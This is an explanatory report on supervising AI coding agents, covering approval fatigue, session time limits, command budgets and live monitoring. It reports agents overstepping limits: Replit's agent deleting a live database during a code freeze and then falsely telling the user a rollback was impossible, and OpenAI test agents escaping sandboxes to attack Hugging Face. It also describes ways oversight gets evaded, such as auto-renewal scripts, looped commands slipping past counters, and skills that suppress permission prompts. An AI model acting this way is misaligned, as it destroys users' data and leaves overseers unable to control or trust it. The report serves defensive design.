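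Unlike fatigue within one session, a habit that develops over weeks won't disappear after a break. The French technology site Clubic, reporting on the same interview, adds that the decline in how carefully people review agents' actions can go unnoticed for much longer, with no serious incident to correct it. The log records an approval whether or not the reviewer read the command.

Brandwine also describes an agent that persists with a destructive approach. Asked to upgrade a database, it tries to delete the database and create it again. If it gets a refusal without a reason, it tries another way to delete the database. According to Brandwine, telling the agent that the action is forbidden because it would disrupt production works much better. One correct refusal from a reviewer may therefore not be enough. If the reviewer had a 13.6% chance of refusing each attempt, the chance of refusing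 two in a row would be under 2%. The real chance should be higher, because the first refusal would probably make the reviewer more alert, but the agent can keep trying.

Amazon's alternative keeps a person responsible for what an agent does without requiring their approval for each step. Every agent has its own identity, and the logs record who it was acting for. Fixed rules prohibit destructive actions, each agent has a maximum set of permissions, and narrower policies apply depending on the task. The Next Web notes that none of this is foolproof.

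Brandwine bases his account on experience and analogy, and the reports of the interview contain no measured catch rate. Amazon also sells tools that apply such policies to agents. Still, his prediction that reviewers get worse with repetition fits Anthropic's test, in which the catch rate was lower late in the session. His prediction may be harder to reconcile with the law. Clubic points out that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems without distinguishing between slow and fast ones. A company could meet such a requirement with a reviewer who approves nearly everything, but get very little protection.

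### What users approve in practice

According to Anthropic's usage data, people using Claude Code on their own projects, where they have something to lose, approve 97% of permission prompts. The company takes this as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex.

The approval rate alone can't show how many dangerous commands people catch. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of commands. Comparing commands with plans is more informative. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so the same people do push back when asked about the direction of the work. Some of those rejections must concern taste or missing requirements, since a safe plan may still not be what the user wanted. People engage more with plans, but they might still miss a dangerous one.

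In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of users said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. People may overstate how careful they are when asked. But 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, so the engineer might well skim 50 requests to read log files and then stop to check a deletion. This selective attention is the best reason to think that experienced people do better on their own systems than the testers did.

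Many users have removed some or all of the prompts. Anthropic's figures for June 2026 show that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a rule that lets certain shell commands run without asking. Some of these rules are very broad. The company reports that 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow any command that starts a programming language such as Python. The second kind is nearly as permissive as the first, because a Python program can delete files, send data or run other commands. (The post doesn't make clear whether these two figures are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule.)

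A quarter of interactive sessions started in another setting, bypass permissions mode, which turns the prompts off. Without prompts, people can't catch dangerous commands at the approval stage, so how well prompts protect a team depends partly on how many of its sessions still have them.

Approval prompts can also disappear without the user deciding anything, because add-on instruction files, called skills, can instruct an agent not to ask. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (Sanko and Tian, 2026) estimates that about one in seventeen skills contains a line that loosens oversight.

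### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

People who turn off approval prompts may be changing how they supervise the agent rather than neglecting it. Anthropic's February study of agent autonomy found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced people also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions.

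Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift in how people supervise agents. New users check each command before it runs, so they have little reason to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, and they may be better at recognizing when that happens. If they had simply stopped paying attention, their interruptions should have fallen.

Salerno and colleagues found a similar mix of methods. In their survey, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent while it works, and 52.3% said they check the result after it finishes. Checking afterwards gives the shop little protection, since the backups may already be gone.

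There are other possible explanations for the interruptions, several of which Anthropic acknowledges. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more guidance. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, so some of the shift toward automatic approval may reflect people changing a setting they disliked. Because both trends are averages over many users, the people who approve everything automatically may not be the same people who interrupt. In that case, some experienced users supervise closely while others hardly supervise at all.

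People's reasons for interrupting agents also suggest that danger is seldom the cause. Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions and found that 32% were to supply missing technical context or a correction, the most common reason. Another 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of the interruptions will have prevented damage, but stopping a harmful command is not among the five most common reasons.

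An interruption also comes later than a refusal. An engineer who sees the deletion scroll past can only prevent the next command, while refusing the prompt would have saved the backups. Interrupting works best against harm that builds up over many steps, such as when an agent has misunderstood the task and is slowly changing the wrong files. Anthropic didn't measure how often experienced users interrupt in time, so the 9% is evidence that they are watching but can't be compared with the 13.6% of dangerous commands that testers refused.

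## Which harms a shorter session prevents

If a dangerous command gets past the engineer, a session limit can only stop the commands that come after it. Deleting the online shop's backups takes one command, so the damage is complete even if the session ends right after. But copying the customer database out in small pieces takes hundreds of commands, so ending the session halfway through protects half the records.

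A shorter session reduces the number of commands an agent runs after its first harmful one. This helps only when the harm grows with each further command.

### Three deletions

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's coding agent. On the ninth day, according to Tom's Hardware, he discovered that it had deleted his live database. Fortune (2025) reports that this wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

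Lemkin had let the agent build and change his application, but then declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change a production system. According to Analytics India Magazine, an instruction file also barred the agent from making more changes without explicit permission. The agent found what looked like an empty database and, assuming this was safe, ran a database push, which applies changes to a database's structure. The freeze was only a written instruction, and the agent could still change the live database. On 20 July, Lemkin complained that he had no way to enforce a freeze. By his account in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), the agent broke the freeze again seconds later.

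The press accounts leave out how long the agent had been running, how many commands it had run and exactly when it deleted the data. Lemkin seems to have found the loss when he came back to work, because he posted about a deletion "between my last session and now". The agent wrote that it had destroyed "months of work in seconds". That is weak evidence, because the agent also told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back to an earlier state, and the rollback worked when he tried it.

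*How I Dropped Our Production Database*, a post in Alexey Grigorev's newsletter, alexeyondata, gives a timeline of a deletion in February 2026. Grigorev, an engineer who runs an online course platform, started moving a different website to Amazon's cloud with Claude Code at about 10 p.m. He let the agent run Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud systems from a written description. Terraform keeps a record of what already exists, called a state file, and Grigorev had left his on an old computer. Fortune (2026) likewise traces the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop.

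Without the state file, Terraform began building everything again. Grigorev saw an implausibly long list of new systems, stopped the agent and told it to delete only the duplicates. For comparison, he then gave it the old state file, which also listed the live course platform. The agent replaced the current state file with the old one, and Grigorev didn't notice. It announced that it would run `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything listed in the state file, because this would be cleaner than removing the duplicates one by one. Grigorev thought that sounded logical and let it continue.

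By about 11 p.m., the course database and its automatic snapshots were gone. One table in the database had held 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev noticed soon after the command finished, when he opened the platform and it was down. Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that he couldn't see from his own account and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion.

Grigorev was at the screen and had already stopped the agent once that evening. He also read its reason for the deletion command before the command ran. His timeline describes an auto-approve command, which skips Terraform's confirmation prompt. A 30-minute session limit would have ended the session before the deletion. But with the duplicates still there, he would probably have approved another session, so the limit would have helped only if the pause had led him to check what the agent was about to do.

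The third case is a 13-hour interruption to an Amazon cloud system in mid-December 2025. The Financial Times reported it, citing four people familiar with the matter, but Amazon disputes the cause. As GeekWire recounts the report, engineers had let Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". This resembles the database upgrade in Brandwine's example. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the AI tools reportedly had an operator's permissions, and no second engineer had to review the changes.

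Amazon attributes the interruption to user error, saying someone had set up a role with the wrong permissions. It argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. The company says the disruption was brief and affected, in one of its 39 regions, a service that shows customers their cloud spending. It says no customer asked about it. In a statement The Decoder quotes, Amazon called the involvement of AI tools "a coincidence". It has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

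Amazon's post doesn't address the reported deletion or the 13-hour figure. Neither side says how long Kiro had been running, when a person noticed or whether any data was permanently lost. The 13 hours is the length of the outage, and the deletion may have taken seconds. If Amazon is right about the cause, a shorter session would have done little to prevent the outage, since the same permissions would have allowed the same command in the first minute.

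### An attack that built up over days

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It had approved a set of test tasks in isolated environments, with no internet access and weaker safeguards than its public products have. Some of the agents escaped these environments and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which both study risks from AI, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the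 agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

No single command did all the damage in the attack on Hugging Face. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the attacker moved through its systems over a weekend and that its log of the attack contained more than 17,000 events. That is about six events a minute if they were spread evenly over 48 hours. A person who spent 15 seconds on each event would need about 71 hours to read them all. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse the log and finished in hours.

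Hugging Face detected the intrusion early the next week and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on 19 July led the company to its agents' activity, which it connected to Hugging Face on 20 July, nine days after the attack began. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials it had found in its own investigation, and Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them.

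Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the affected credentials and found no tampering with its public models or datasets. But if someone has already copied a private repository, rebuilding the server does not delete their copy.

The timing suggests that an earlier stop would have prevented much of the harm. The agents first posted on their main shared board on the evening of 8 July, more than two days before the attack began. Wijk and colleagues found that the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, though they could not establish why the runs ended. OpenAI also found that the agents behind most of the activity had used an unusually large amount of reasoning effort, and that some turned to riskier strategies as that effort grew.

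Limiting each agent separately might have achieved much less, because new batches of agents joined on 10 and 11 July and could read what earlier ones had left. Hugging Face describes the attack as coming from many short-lived environments, so the harm built up even though each one was brief. OpenAI had cleared an earlier message board in the days after 5 July, but the agents had a new one by 8 July. To stop this kind of harm, a limit has to cover the whole group of agents and remove any notes and credentials a later session could use.

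### What a shorter limit changes

Suppose an attacker redirects the shop's repair agent to copy customer records, 50 with each command. At 20 commands a minute, it copies 1,000 records a minute. If the copying is equally likely to start at any point in a 60-minute session, an average of 30 minutes remain, so the attacker gets 30,000 records on average. In a 15-minute session, an average of 7.5 minutes remain, and the attacker gets 7,500. In general, if harm is equally likely to start at any point in a session of T minutes and then builds up at a steady rate of h per minute, the expected harm is hT/2, so cutting the session length to a quarter cuts the expected harm to a quarter.

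The repair may still need an hour of work, which would take four of the shorter sessions. Shorter sessions reduce the harm only if the copying stops when a session ends and does not resume in the next one. The copying can continue if the agent's software renews the session automatically, or if the agent reads the same planted instruction in the log during the next session.

When each step opens up more systems, as in the Hugging Face attack, more damage happens in later minutes than in earlier ones. If the total harm grew with the square of the time since it began, a session a quarter as long would cut the harm to a sixteenth. But an attacker who expects a short session can take the most valuable records first, and the limit then prevents less harm than this formula suggests.

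Splitting a repair into shorter sessions doesn't by itself reduce the risk of a single destructive command. Suppose each command has a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the backups. Over a repair of 1,200 commands, the risk is about 11%. If the engineer splits the repair into four sessions of 300 commands, the risk is about 3% per session but still about 11% in total, because the agent runs the same commands. The total risk falls only if the agent does less work or the engineer uses the breaks to check what it will do next.

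### How often a command can't be undone

Commands that can't be undone seem to be rare. Anthropic reported a rate of 0.8% in its February study, which would be about ten in a session of 1,200 commands. Most of those are presumably intended, since the study's example is sending an email to a customer, so destructive mistakes should be much rarer.

But 0.8% is an average across thousands of customers, and the share in a single session may be very different. Software engineering made up nearly half of the commands. The study also sampled individual commands rather than whole deployments, so agents that make long runs of repeated file edits count for more. An agent editing code that the team can restore from its repository might run 1,200 commands, none of them irreversible. If nine in ten sessions of that length had no irreversible commands and the tenth had 96, or 8%, the average would still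 be 0.8%.

The shop's repair is probably closer to the riskier end. Claude also scored groups of similar commands for risk from 1 to 10. Deploying fixes to production web applications averaged 3.6, which is among the higher scores the study lists, and the highest was 6.0. About 80% of the commands came from agents that seemed to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a person's approval, so an agent with full control of a server could well run irreversible commands more often. The sample also included tests and possibly simulated actions, which could make the figure too high or too low.

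Whether a command can be undone also depends on facts that the command doesn't show, such as whether a working backup exists. The Replit and Terraform deletions turned out to be reversible, but Lemkin's agent told him that his couldn't be reversed, and Grigorev had to consider that his data might be gone permanently.

### Protecting against a single command

A team can block irreversible commands, require separate approval for each one, or keep a tested backup so that it can undo the damage.

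| Case | Shorter session | Block | Separate approval | Tested backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Little effect | Prevents the deletion | Works if the prompt names the live database | Restores the data |
| Terraform | Helps if the break leads to a check | Prevents the deletion | Works if the prompt lists what will go | Restores the data much sooner |
| Kiro | Little effect | Prevents the deletion | Works if a second engineer sees the risk | May shorten the outage |
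| Hugging Face | Limits the attack if it covers all the agents | Stops some steps, but the agents can try others | Little effect, since the agents had already gone beyond what OpenAI approved | Can't retrieve copied data |

A block works only if the agent can't remove it. After the deletion, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and production databases, so that an agent working on an application would not change live data. Grigorev turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and Amazon's cloud, but he points out that someone can still switch it off from the command line. An agent with permission to do that could delete the database in two or three commands instead of one. The team should therefore give permission to lift the protection only to an account that the agent can't use.

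A separate approval has to show what the command will affect. Grigorev let `terraform destroy` run after reading the agent's explanation, so he would probably have approved a prompt that repeated it. Before a command runs, Terraform can list every system it would delete, and a production database stands out in such a list. Grigorev now has the agent's tools generate only a plan, which he reads before running the commands himself. This takes more of his time, but even if he shares the agent's misunderstanding, he sees the list before anything is deleted.

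Backups need protection from the command that deletes the database. Grigorev had relied on automatic snapshots that he had never fully tested, and the command deleted them along with the database. He now keeps copies that Terraform does not manage. Every night at about 3 a.m., a program spends 20 to 30 minutes building a new database from the 2 a.m. backup, then runs a simple query to confirm that the data is readable.

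Restoring even a working nightly backup loses whatever changed after it was made. Grigorev's database disappeared at 11 p.m., when a 2 a.m. copy would have been 21 hours old. Point-in-time restore, which can return a database to a chosen moment, narrows that gap. Replit's *Data recovery* lists it for production databases, with seven days of history on the Core plan. A customer on that plan who notices a deletion more than a week later can no longer restore the database to the moment before it.

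## Setting the time limit and the command budget

An absolute limit ends a session after a set time, whatever the agent is doing. It is the simplest limit to set, and it still works if everyone forgets that the session is open. But it does not cap the number of commands. In an hour, the shop's repair agent would run about 156 commands at the average rate that Zhu and colleagues measured, 840 at the rate of a busy spell, and 1,200 at the rate in the running example.

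The effect of an idle limit depends on what counts as activity. Session Manager, a tool for opening a command line on servers in the Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud, ends a session after 20 idle minutes by default. According to AWS's *Specify an idle session timeout value*, typing, resizing the window and reconnecting after a network fault restart the countdown. A busy agent would rarely reach the limit, but one that waits 25 minutes for a software build without typing could lose its session even though nothing was wrong.

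The countdown is more useful if it measures the reviewer's activity. For example, it could restart only when the engineer judges a command, and the session could pause after five minutes without a judgement. If the engineer leaves the desk, an agent running 20 commands a minute can then run at most 100 more. *Session Management*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), takes a similar approach to people's login sessions. It bases the inactivity timeout on the activity of the person who logged in, and it prohibits services from treating an access token alone as a sign that this person is present.

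A command budget is the number of commands a session may run before it needs a new approval. It limits how much the engineer has to read, however fast the agent works. It doesn't limit time, so an agent that finishes early leaves unused commands that someone who stole the session could run the next day. The session therefore also needs an absolute time limit. A team can also cap the command rate. At 4 commands a minute, no review backlog would form, but the 1,200-command repair would take five hours.

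A spending limit caps a session's spending on calls to the language model. GitHub's *Set AI credit session limits in Copilot CLI and SDK* (2026) describes a limit for its Copilot coding agent that covers the whole session, including subagents, so it can catch work that doesn't appear in the main agent's log. GitHub calls this a soft cap because a response already under way finishes before the agent stops. Cost is a poor measure of danger, though, since deleting a directory costs about as much as listing it.

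A checkpoint stops the agent at a chosen point in the work and waits for a review. In the server repair, sensible points would be after the diagnosis, before the first deletion and before the database restart. Unlike a budget, which can run out in the middle of a change, a well-placed checkpoint comes between changes. If the agent has to decide what counts as a deletion, it may treat the removal of old backups as tidying up and carry on. A program outside the agent can check for particular commands instead.

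### Starting from the time available for review

If the engineer can spend one hour reviewing at 4 commands a minute, the session can have a budget of 240 commands. The agent uses them in 12 minutes. The engineer reviews 48 commands in that time and needs another 48 minutes for the remaining 192.

A team can instead start from the largest backlog it will accept. If it allows 80 unread commands, and the backlog grows by r − c = 16 a minute, the session can last 5 minutes. The agent runs 100 commands, the engineer reads 20 of them, and the other 80 take 20 more minutes. For a backlog cap of B:

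session length = B / (r − c)

command budget = rB / (r − c)

Both formulas apply only when r is greater than c. At the measured average of 2.6 commands a minute, the engineer keeps up and the cap never ends the session, so the session also needs an absolute limit.

The table applies these rules to the 1,200-command repair. It assumes that the agent gets a new session only after the engineer has read everything, and that each new session continues without repeating any work.

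| Rule | Session length | Sessions needed | Longest wait for review | Repair finished after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour, no budget | 60 minutes | 1 | 4 hours | 1 hour |
| Budget of 240 | 12 minutes | 5 | 48 minutes | 4 hours 12 minutes |
| Backlog cap of 80 | 5 minutes | 12 | 20 minutes | 4 hours 40 minutes |

If the engineer reads every command, the size of the budget has little effect on when the repair finishes. Reading 1,200 commands takes five hours in every row. The smaller budget more than halves the longest wait before someone judges a command and adds only 28 minutes to the repair. But either budget keeps the shop's server broken for more than four hours instead of one hour, which few owners would accept.

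### Relaxing the limits for harmless reads

The usual solution is to count only commands that could do damage. With the 90% filter from the earlier example, 2 commands a minute count towards the budget, and the backlog cap no longer ends the session. A budget of 240 commands would last two hours. The whole repair uses 120 counted commands, so it fits into a one-hour session.

How long a session can run under these limits depends heavily on which commands the filter exempts. If the filter exempted only plain reads, which were 23% of commands in the Stanford coding data, the budget of 240 would last less than 16 minutes instead of 12, and the backlog cap would allow 7 minutes instead of 5.

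After exempting reads, the team should base the budget on what the task needs rather than on how many commands the engineer has time to read, which would allow a much larger budget. Suppose a planted instruction takes over the agent after 30 minutes, when it has used 60 counted commands, and every later command is a deletion. With a budget of 240, the agent can run 180 deletions over nine minutes before the session ends. With a budget of 150, which is still 30 more than the normal repair needs, it can run 90.

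Some reads also need to count against the budget. Copying the customer database means reading it and sending the results somewhere, so exempting all reads would let a thief take the records without using any of the budget. The engineer could exempt reads of the logs and the process list but count any query to the customer tables. A separate ceiling on all commands, perhaps 1,300 for this repair, would limit the damage from a mistake in the filter.

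### Time limits designed for people

Most existing settings limit time. AWS, for example, lets a person or program take on a role, which is a set of permissions with temporary credentials. According to AWS's *Methods to assume a role*, these credentials last one hour by default. The shortest duration is 15 minutes, and the account owner can set the longest to as much as 12 hours. When a program uses one role to take on another, which is called role chaining, the new credentials last at most an hour.

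Session Manager sessions have no absolute time limit unless someone sets one, which can be anything from 1 to 1,440 minutes, according to AWS's *Specify maximum session duration*. AWS's *Working with Session Manager* (2025) adds that the length of a role session does not affect a Session Manager session that is already open. An engineer who sets the role to one hour and leaves Session Manager on its defaults has therefore set no absolute limit on the agent's shell.

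Where the agent runs can also affect how long its access lasts. AWS gives programs on its rented servers temporary credentials and renews them automatically, so that ordinary software doesn't fail when a credential expires. The role's maximum duration doesn't apply to these credentials, so an agent installed on the shop's own server would keep its access for as long as the server kept that role.

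SSH certificates, such as the one in Okta's demonstration, also carry an expiry time. The widely used OpenSSH software checks it when a connection opens but doesn't close the connection when the certificate expires. An agent with a five-minute certificate must therefore log in within those five minutes, but it can stay connected longer unless a separate limit ends the session. Ping Identity's *What is Agent Privilege?* describes a product that uses SSH certificates to control coding agents' access to code repositories. The customer decides how long each grant of access lasts.

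Government rules give firmer numbers, but they concern people. NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels* defines three levels of login security. The highest requires a person to log in again at least every 12 hours and recommends it after 15 minutes of inactivity. The middle level recommends a new login at least every 24 hours, or after one hour of inactivity, and the lowest allows 30 days with no idle limit. Logging in again confirms that the right person is still there. An agent running 20 commands a minute could run 14,400 in the 12 hours that the strictest level permits.

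NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, includes a control for ending sessions automatically, and each organisation chooses the conditions. According to Open Security Architecture's copy of the text, these can include inactivity, a security incident or a time-of-day restriction. Ending the session also ends its processes, except those the user created to continue afterwards. An agent can create such a process with one command, so a team may have to stop it separately.

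### Limits designed for agents

Coding agents now offer limits on work as well as time, though often only for unattended runs. Anthropic's *CLI reference* lists two for Claude Code's non-interactive mode, which scripts use. One limits the number of turns, which are unlimited by default. In each turn, the model responds and its tools run. Since a turn can contain several commands, a limit of 240 turns may allow more than 240 commands. The other limit stops the run when estimated spending on model calls reaches a set dollar amount.

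Arbiter's *Session Management* combines a time limit with a command budget. Arbiter is a gateway between an agent and its tools. Each session has a declared intent, a list of permitted tools, a time limit and a maximum number of calls. The gateway checks every call against those terms before passing it on. It can also limit calls per minute and the sensitivity of the data the agent may reach.

By default, an Arbiter session is limited to one hour and 1,000 calls. An agent making 20 calls a minute would reach the call limit after 50 minutes, which would end the session, but an engineer would need more than four hours to read those calls. The example in Arbiter's documentation allows 200 calls in an hour and at most 30 a minute, which is closer to what one person could review. The agent could still make all 200 calls in under seven minutes, and a reviewer would need 50 minutes to read them.

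Alpacon, which sells software for controlling access to servers, relies more on permissions and checkpoints. Its *Governed access for AI agents* describes a work session with a stated purpose, permitted operations, named servers and an expiry time. When the agent asks for administrator rights, the software holds the request until a person approves it. If a step needs a second login factor, only a person can supply it.

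For the shop, such a session could give the agent access only to the one broken server. The session's purpose, servers and expiry time would not limit how many ordinary commands the agent ran there. If the account can delete the backups without administrator rights, the checkpoint won't catch that either, so the team would need to give the backups a different owner.

AWS also sells AgentCore, a service that runs agents on its own machines. According to AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore lifecycle settings*, each machine stops by default after 15 minutes idle or eight hours in total, mainly to avoid paying for unused machines. The eight-hour clock can't be reset, but the session can resume on a new machine, so the agent can keep working past eight hours. *Amazon launches runtime instances for Bedrock agents* (Tarre, 2026) reports that a version introduced in August 2026 supports sessions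 of up to 14 days. An agent running continuously at 2.6 commands a minute would run about 52,000 commands in 14 days.

| Setting | Default | Range |
|---|---|---|
| AWS role credentials | 1 hour | 15 minutes to 12 hours |
| Session Manager, absolute limit | None | 1 minute to 24 hours |
| Session Manager, idle limit | 20 minutes | 1 to 60 minutes |
| AgentCore machine, absolute limit | 8 hours | 1 minute to 14 days |
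| AgentCore machine, idle limit | 15 minutes | 1 minute to 14 days |
| Arbiter, absolute limit | 1 hour | Chosen for each session |
| Arbiter, command budget | 1,000 calls | Chosen for each session |
| Claude Code, turn limit | None | Chosen for each non-interactive run |

Of these defaults, only Arbiter's call budget limits the number of commands, and it allows about four times as many as one person can read in an hour.

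### Keeping the clock outside the agent

An agent may not keep accurate track of its own limit. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, gave a coding agent 12 hours of working time to choose a research question, carry out the study and write a draft. A second agent started each run and sent the messages that resumed it after a stop. All five runs finished in time, with 6.5 to 11.7 hours of active work. The research agent made no permission requests. During the runs, the person only supplied an access key and opened the terminal.

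At the average rate Zhu and colleagues measured, an 11.7-hour run would contain about 1,800 commands, which would take a person more than seven hours to read. A spending limit would not have prompted a review, because each research agent spent about $2 of the $20 it had for calls to another model that criticised its ideas.

The 12-hour limit excluded time the research agent spent waiting after it had used up its subscription's allowance. The deadline therefore moved after each stop, and the agent kept its own record of it. During long runs, the agent's software compacted the conversation, replacing earlier messages with a shorter version to save space. In three runs, the agent then mistook an old resumption message for a new one and gave itself up to 260 seconds of extra time. In one of those runs, it noticed the error and removed the extra time.

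The mistake did no damage because every run finished with at least 17 minutes to spare and Fujimura took all the times from the managing agent's records. But at 20 commands a minute, an agent can run about 87 commands in 260 seconds, and the engineer would need about 22 minutes to read them. An agent following a planted instruction to keep working could add hours.

The clock and the command counter should therefore run in a program that the agent can't change, such as a gateway, and that program should refuse commands once either limit is reached. The agent can still see how much time and how many commands remain, so that it can finish cleanly. Keeping the clock running during pauses is also safer, because the deadline is then fixed at the start and never needs adjusting. Fujimura's agent made its mistake while adjusting the deadline for a pause.

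### How limits fail

People can come to approve renewals by reflex, as they do other prompts. When an interactive Copilot session reaches its spending limit, GitHub has the agent ask the user to raise the limit and then continue from where it stopped. This avoids losing work, but the user will usually want the agent to carry on. Claude Code users approve 97% of ordinary permission prompts, and approving renewals could easily become just as routine. An engineer who approves a renewal faster than anyone could read the backlog, such as ten seconds after being shown 80 waiting commands, has not reviewed it.

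The engineer should review the unread commands before getting a renewal request, and the request should show what the agent has changed and what it plans to do next. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, so an engineer will probably think more carefully about a request to approve the next stage of work than about a request for another 240 commands. The number of renewals should also be capped, as in the Cloud Security Alliance's broker model, and the session should end if nobody answers a request.

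Some software lets a script renew a limit without anyone's approval. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's dollar limit does not count spending from earlier runs when someone resumes a conversation. A script that resumes the conversation whenever it stops would therefore get the full amount each time. Reviewers can detect this by looking for several runs with the same conversation history and no approval between them.

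A limit can also stop work halfway. Spacelift, which sells a service that runs changes to cloud systems, warns in *Managing AWS credentials for long-running jobs* of errors in jobs that take over 60 minutes. One of its ways of connecting to AWS uses role chaining, which limits the credentials to an hour. A job that loses access at that point may have created only some of its systems. Signs that a limit is stopping work halfway include errors about expired credentials and new sessions that start by repairing what the last one left.

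Two limits can conflict before either runs out. GitLab's *Limit UploadARN session duration to 1 hour* fixes a fault in software that runs automated jobs. The software requested AWS credentials that lasted as long as the job's time limit. If that limit was two hours, AWS rejected the request because credentials for a chained role can last at most one hour, and the job couldn't upload its files. The fix caps the requested duration at one hour.

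Warnings reduce the number of sessions that end mid-change. Arbiter adds one to its responses when 20% of the time or budget remains. With a budget of 240 commands, the agent would have 48 left, or a little over two minutes at 20 a minute. The team could tell the agent not to start new changes after the warning and to use the remaining commands to leave the server in a working state. The gateway still has to enforce the final limit, because the agent may ignore the instruction.

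Subagents can together exceed a session's limit if each one gets its own. Five subagents with separate budgets of 240 can run 1,200 commands in 12 minutes. In AgentCore, every session has its own timers. Arbiter restricts each agent to ten open sessions by default, so that a compromised agent can't keep opening more to multiply its budget. But ten sessions with default budgets still allow 10,000 calls. A shared budget avoids this. In Claude Code, spending by subagents counts towards a shared dollar limit, and when it is reached, Claude Code stops any subagents still running in the background. If the server's log contains more commands than the session's counter shows, some commands are probably not being counted.

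A credential may also remain valid after the session ends. NIST warns that access tokens, and the refresh tokens that programs use to renew them, could work long after the person has left. This is more likely when sessions are very short. AWS role credentials last at least 15 minutes, so one copied during a five-minute session would still work for ten minutes after the session ended, enough for 200 commands at the example's rate. Any command that uses the credential after the session's recorded end is a sign that the credential outlived the session. A gateway that holds the credential can refuse the agent's requests after five minutes, but if someone has copied the credential, the team has to revoke it.

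A command budget gives the agent a reason to do more with each command. Suppose it has 15 commands left and 40 directories to clear. It could write one loop that deletes all 40, and the counter would record a single command. The agent may not be trying to avoid review, since combining steps also helps it finish on time. Signs of this include longer scripts, commands that run for longer and a growing share of commands that start Python. The team could count each line of a script against the budget, but a short loop would still count as only a few lines, however many directories it deleted. It is safer to require a separate approval for any script that deletes files.

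A team can check for overlong sessions without special software. Trend Micro's *SSM Session Length* shows how to list every open Session Manager session with its start time, and recommends comparing each session's age with the company's maximum. A session well past that age may have been forgotten or may belong to an intruder. This check won't find a short session with thousands of commands, so the team should also sort sessions by command count.

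### The case against short limits

Short limits make the agent repeat some work. If a new session starts without the old conversation, the agent has to read the logs again and find out what it has already changed. If that takes 20 commands each time, splitting the repair into five sessions adds 80 commands, or about 7%, and splitting it into 12 adds 220, or 18%. Products that save the conversation avoid most of this repetition, but they also save any planted instruction the agent has read. The engineer could instead check a short written summary and give it to the next session.

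Short time limits also add interruptions. An engineer who renews a session every five minutes answers 96 requests in an eight-hour shift. That is far fewer requests than if the engineer had to approve every command, but after 50 or more prompts, Anthropic's testers refused only about 5% of the dangerous commands they saw. Renewing a session differs from approving a command, so that rate may not apply. Still, a limit meant to prompt careful review could cause approval fatigue.

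People may then look for ways around the limit. NIST prefers sessions to constant login checks partly because burdensome checks encourage workarounds. An earlier revision of its guidance, *Authenticator Assurance Levels*, required people at the middle level to log in again every 12 hours or after 30 minutes of inactivity, and the current version doubles both times. For an agent, the likely workarounds are a script that approves every renewal or a permanent credential that needs none. Either would leave the shop less protected than a one-hour session with no budget.

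There seems to be no published experiment on whether shorter agent sessions lead to better reviews or less damage. The calculations above assume that the engineer reads during the breaks. If the engineer renews the session without reading, the renewal still shows that someone is there, and an unattended agent will stop because nobody renews its session. One renewal an hour would do this nearly as well as 12, though the agent could run for longer before it stopped.

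Short limits therefore make the most sense when the possible harm builds up with each command and someone has time to read at every break. The server repair meets neither condition well, because its worst mistake takes one command and the engineer wants the shop working again quickly. An hour-long session with a budget of about 150 counted commands and a checkpoint before any deletion would suit it better. The engineer would then spend the longest interruption checking whether the path leads to old logs or to the backups.

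## Watching a session while it runs

The shop's repair agent can run hundreds of commands between checkpoints without anyone approving each one. Live monitoring covers these commands. The engineer can watch them on a screen, a program can check each one before it runs, or a program can monitor the whole session and pause it when a series of commands looks wrong.

| Arrangement | When it can act | Deleting the backups | Copying customer records in small batches |
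|---|---|---|---|
| Person watching a live feed | After a command appears | Too late | Can stop the copying, if they notice it |
| Automated reviewer | Before each command | Can prevent it | May allow every query, because each looks ordinary |
| Sequence monitor | Once a pattern shows | Usually too late | Can stop the copying partway |

### A person watching the feed

Experienced developers rarely watch an agent work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 of them in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Twelve of the 17 used agents every day. Most never made a point of looking at the agent's reasoning as it ran, and the few who checked the reasoning or the action log only skimmed it. They talked far more about reviewing the result afterwards.

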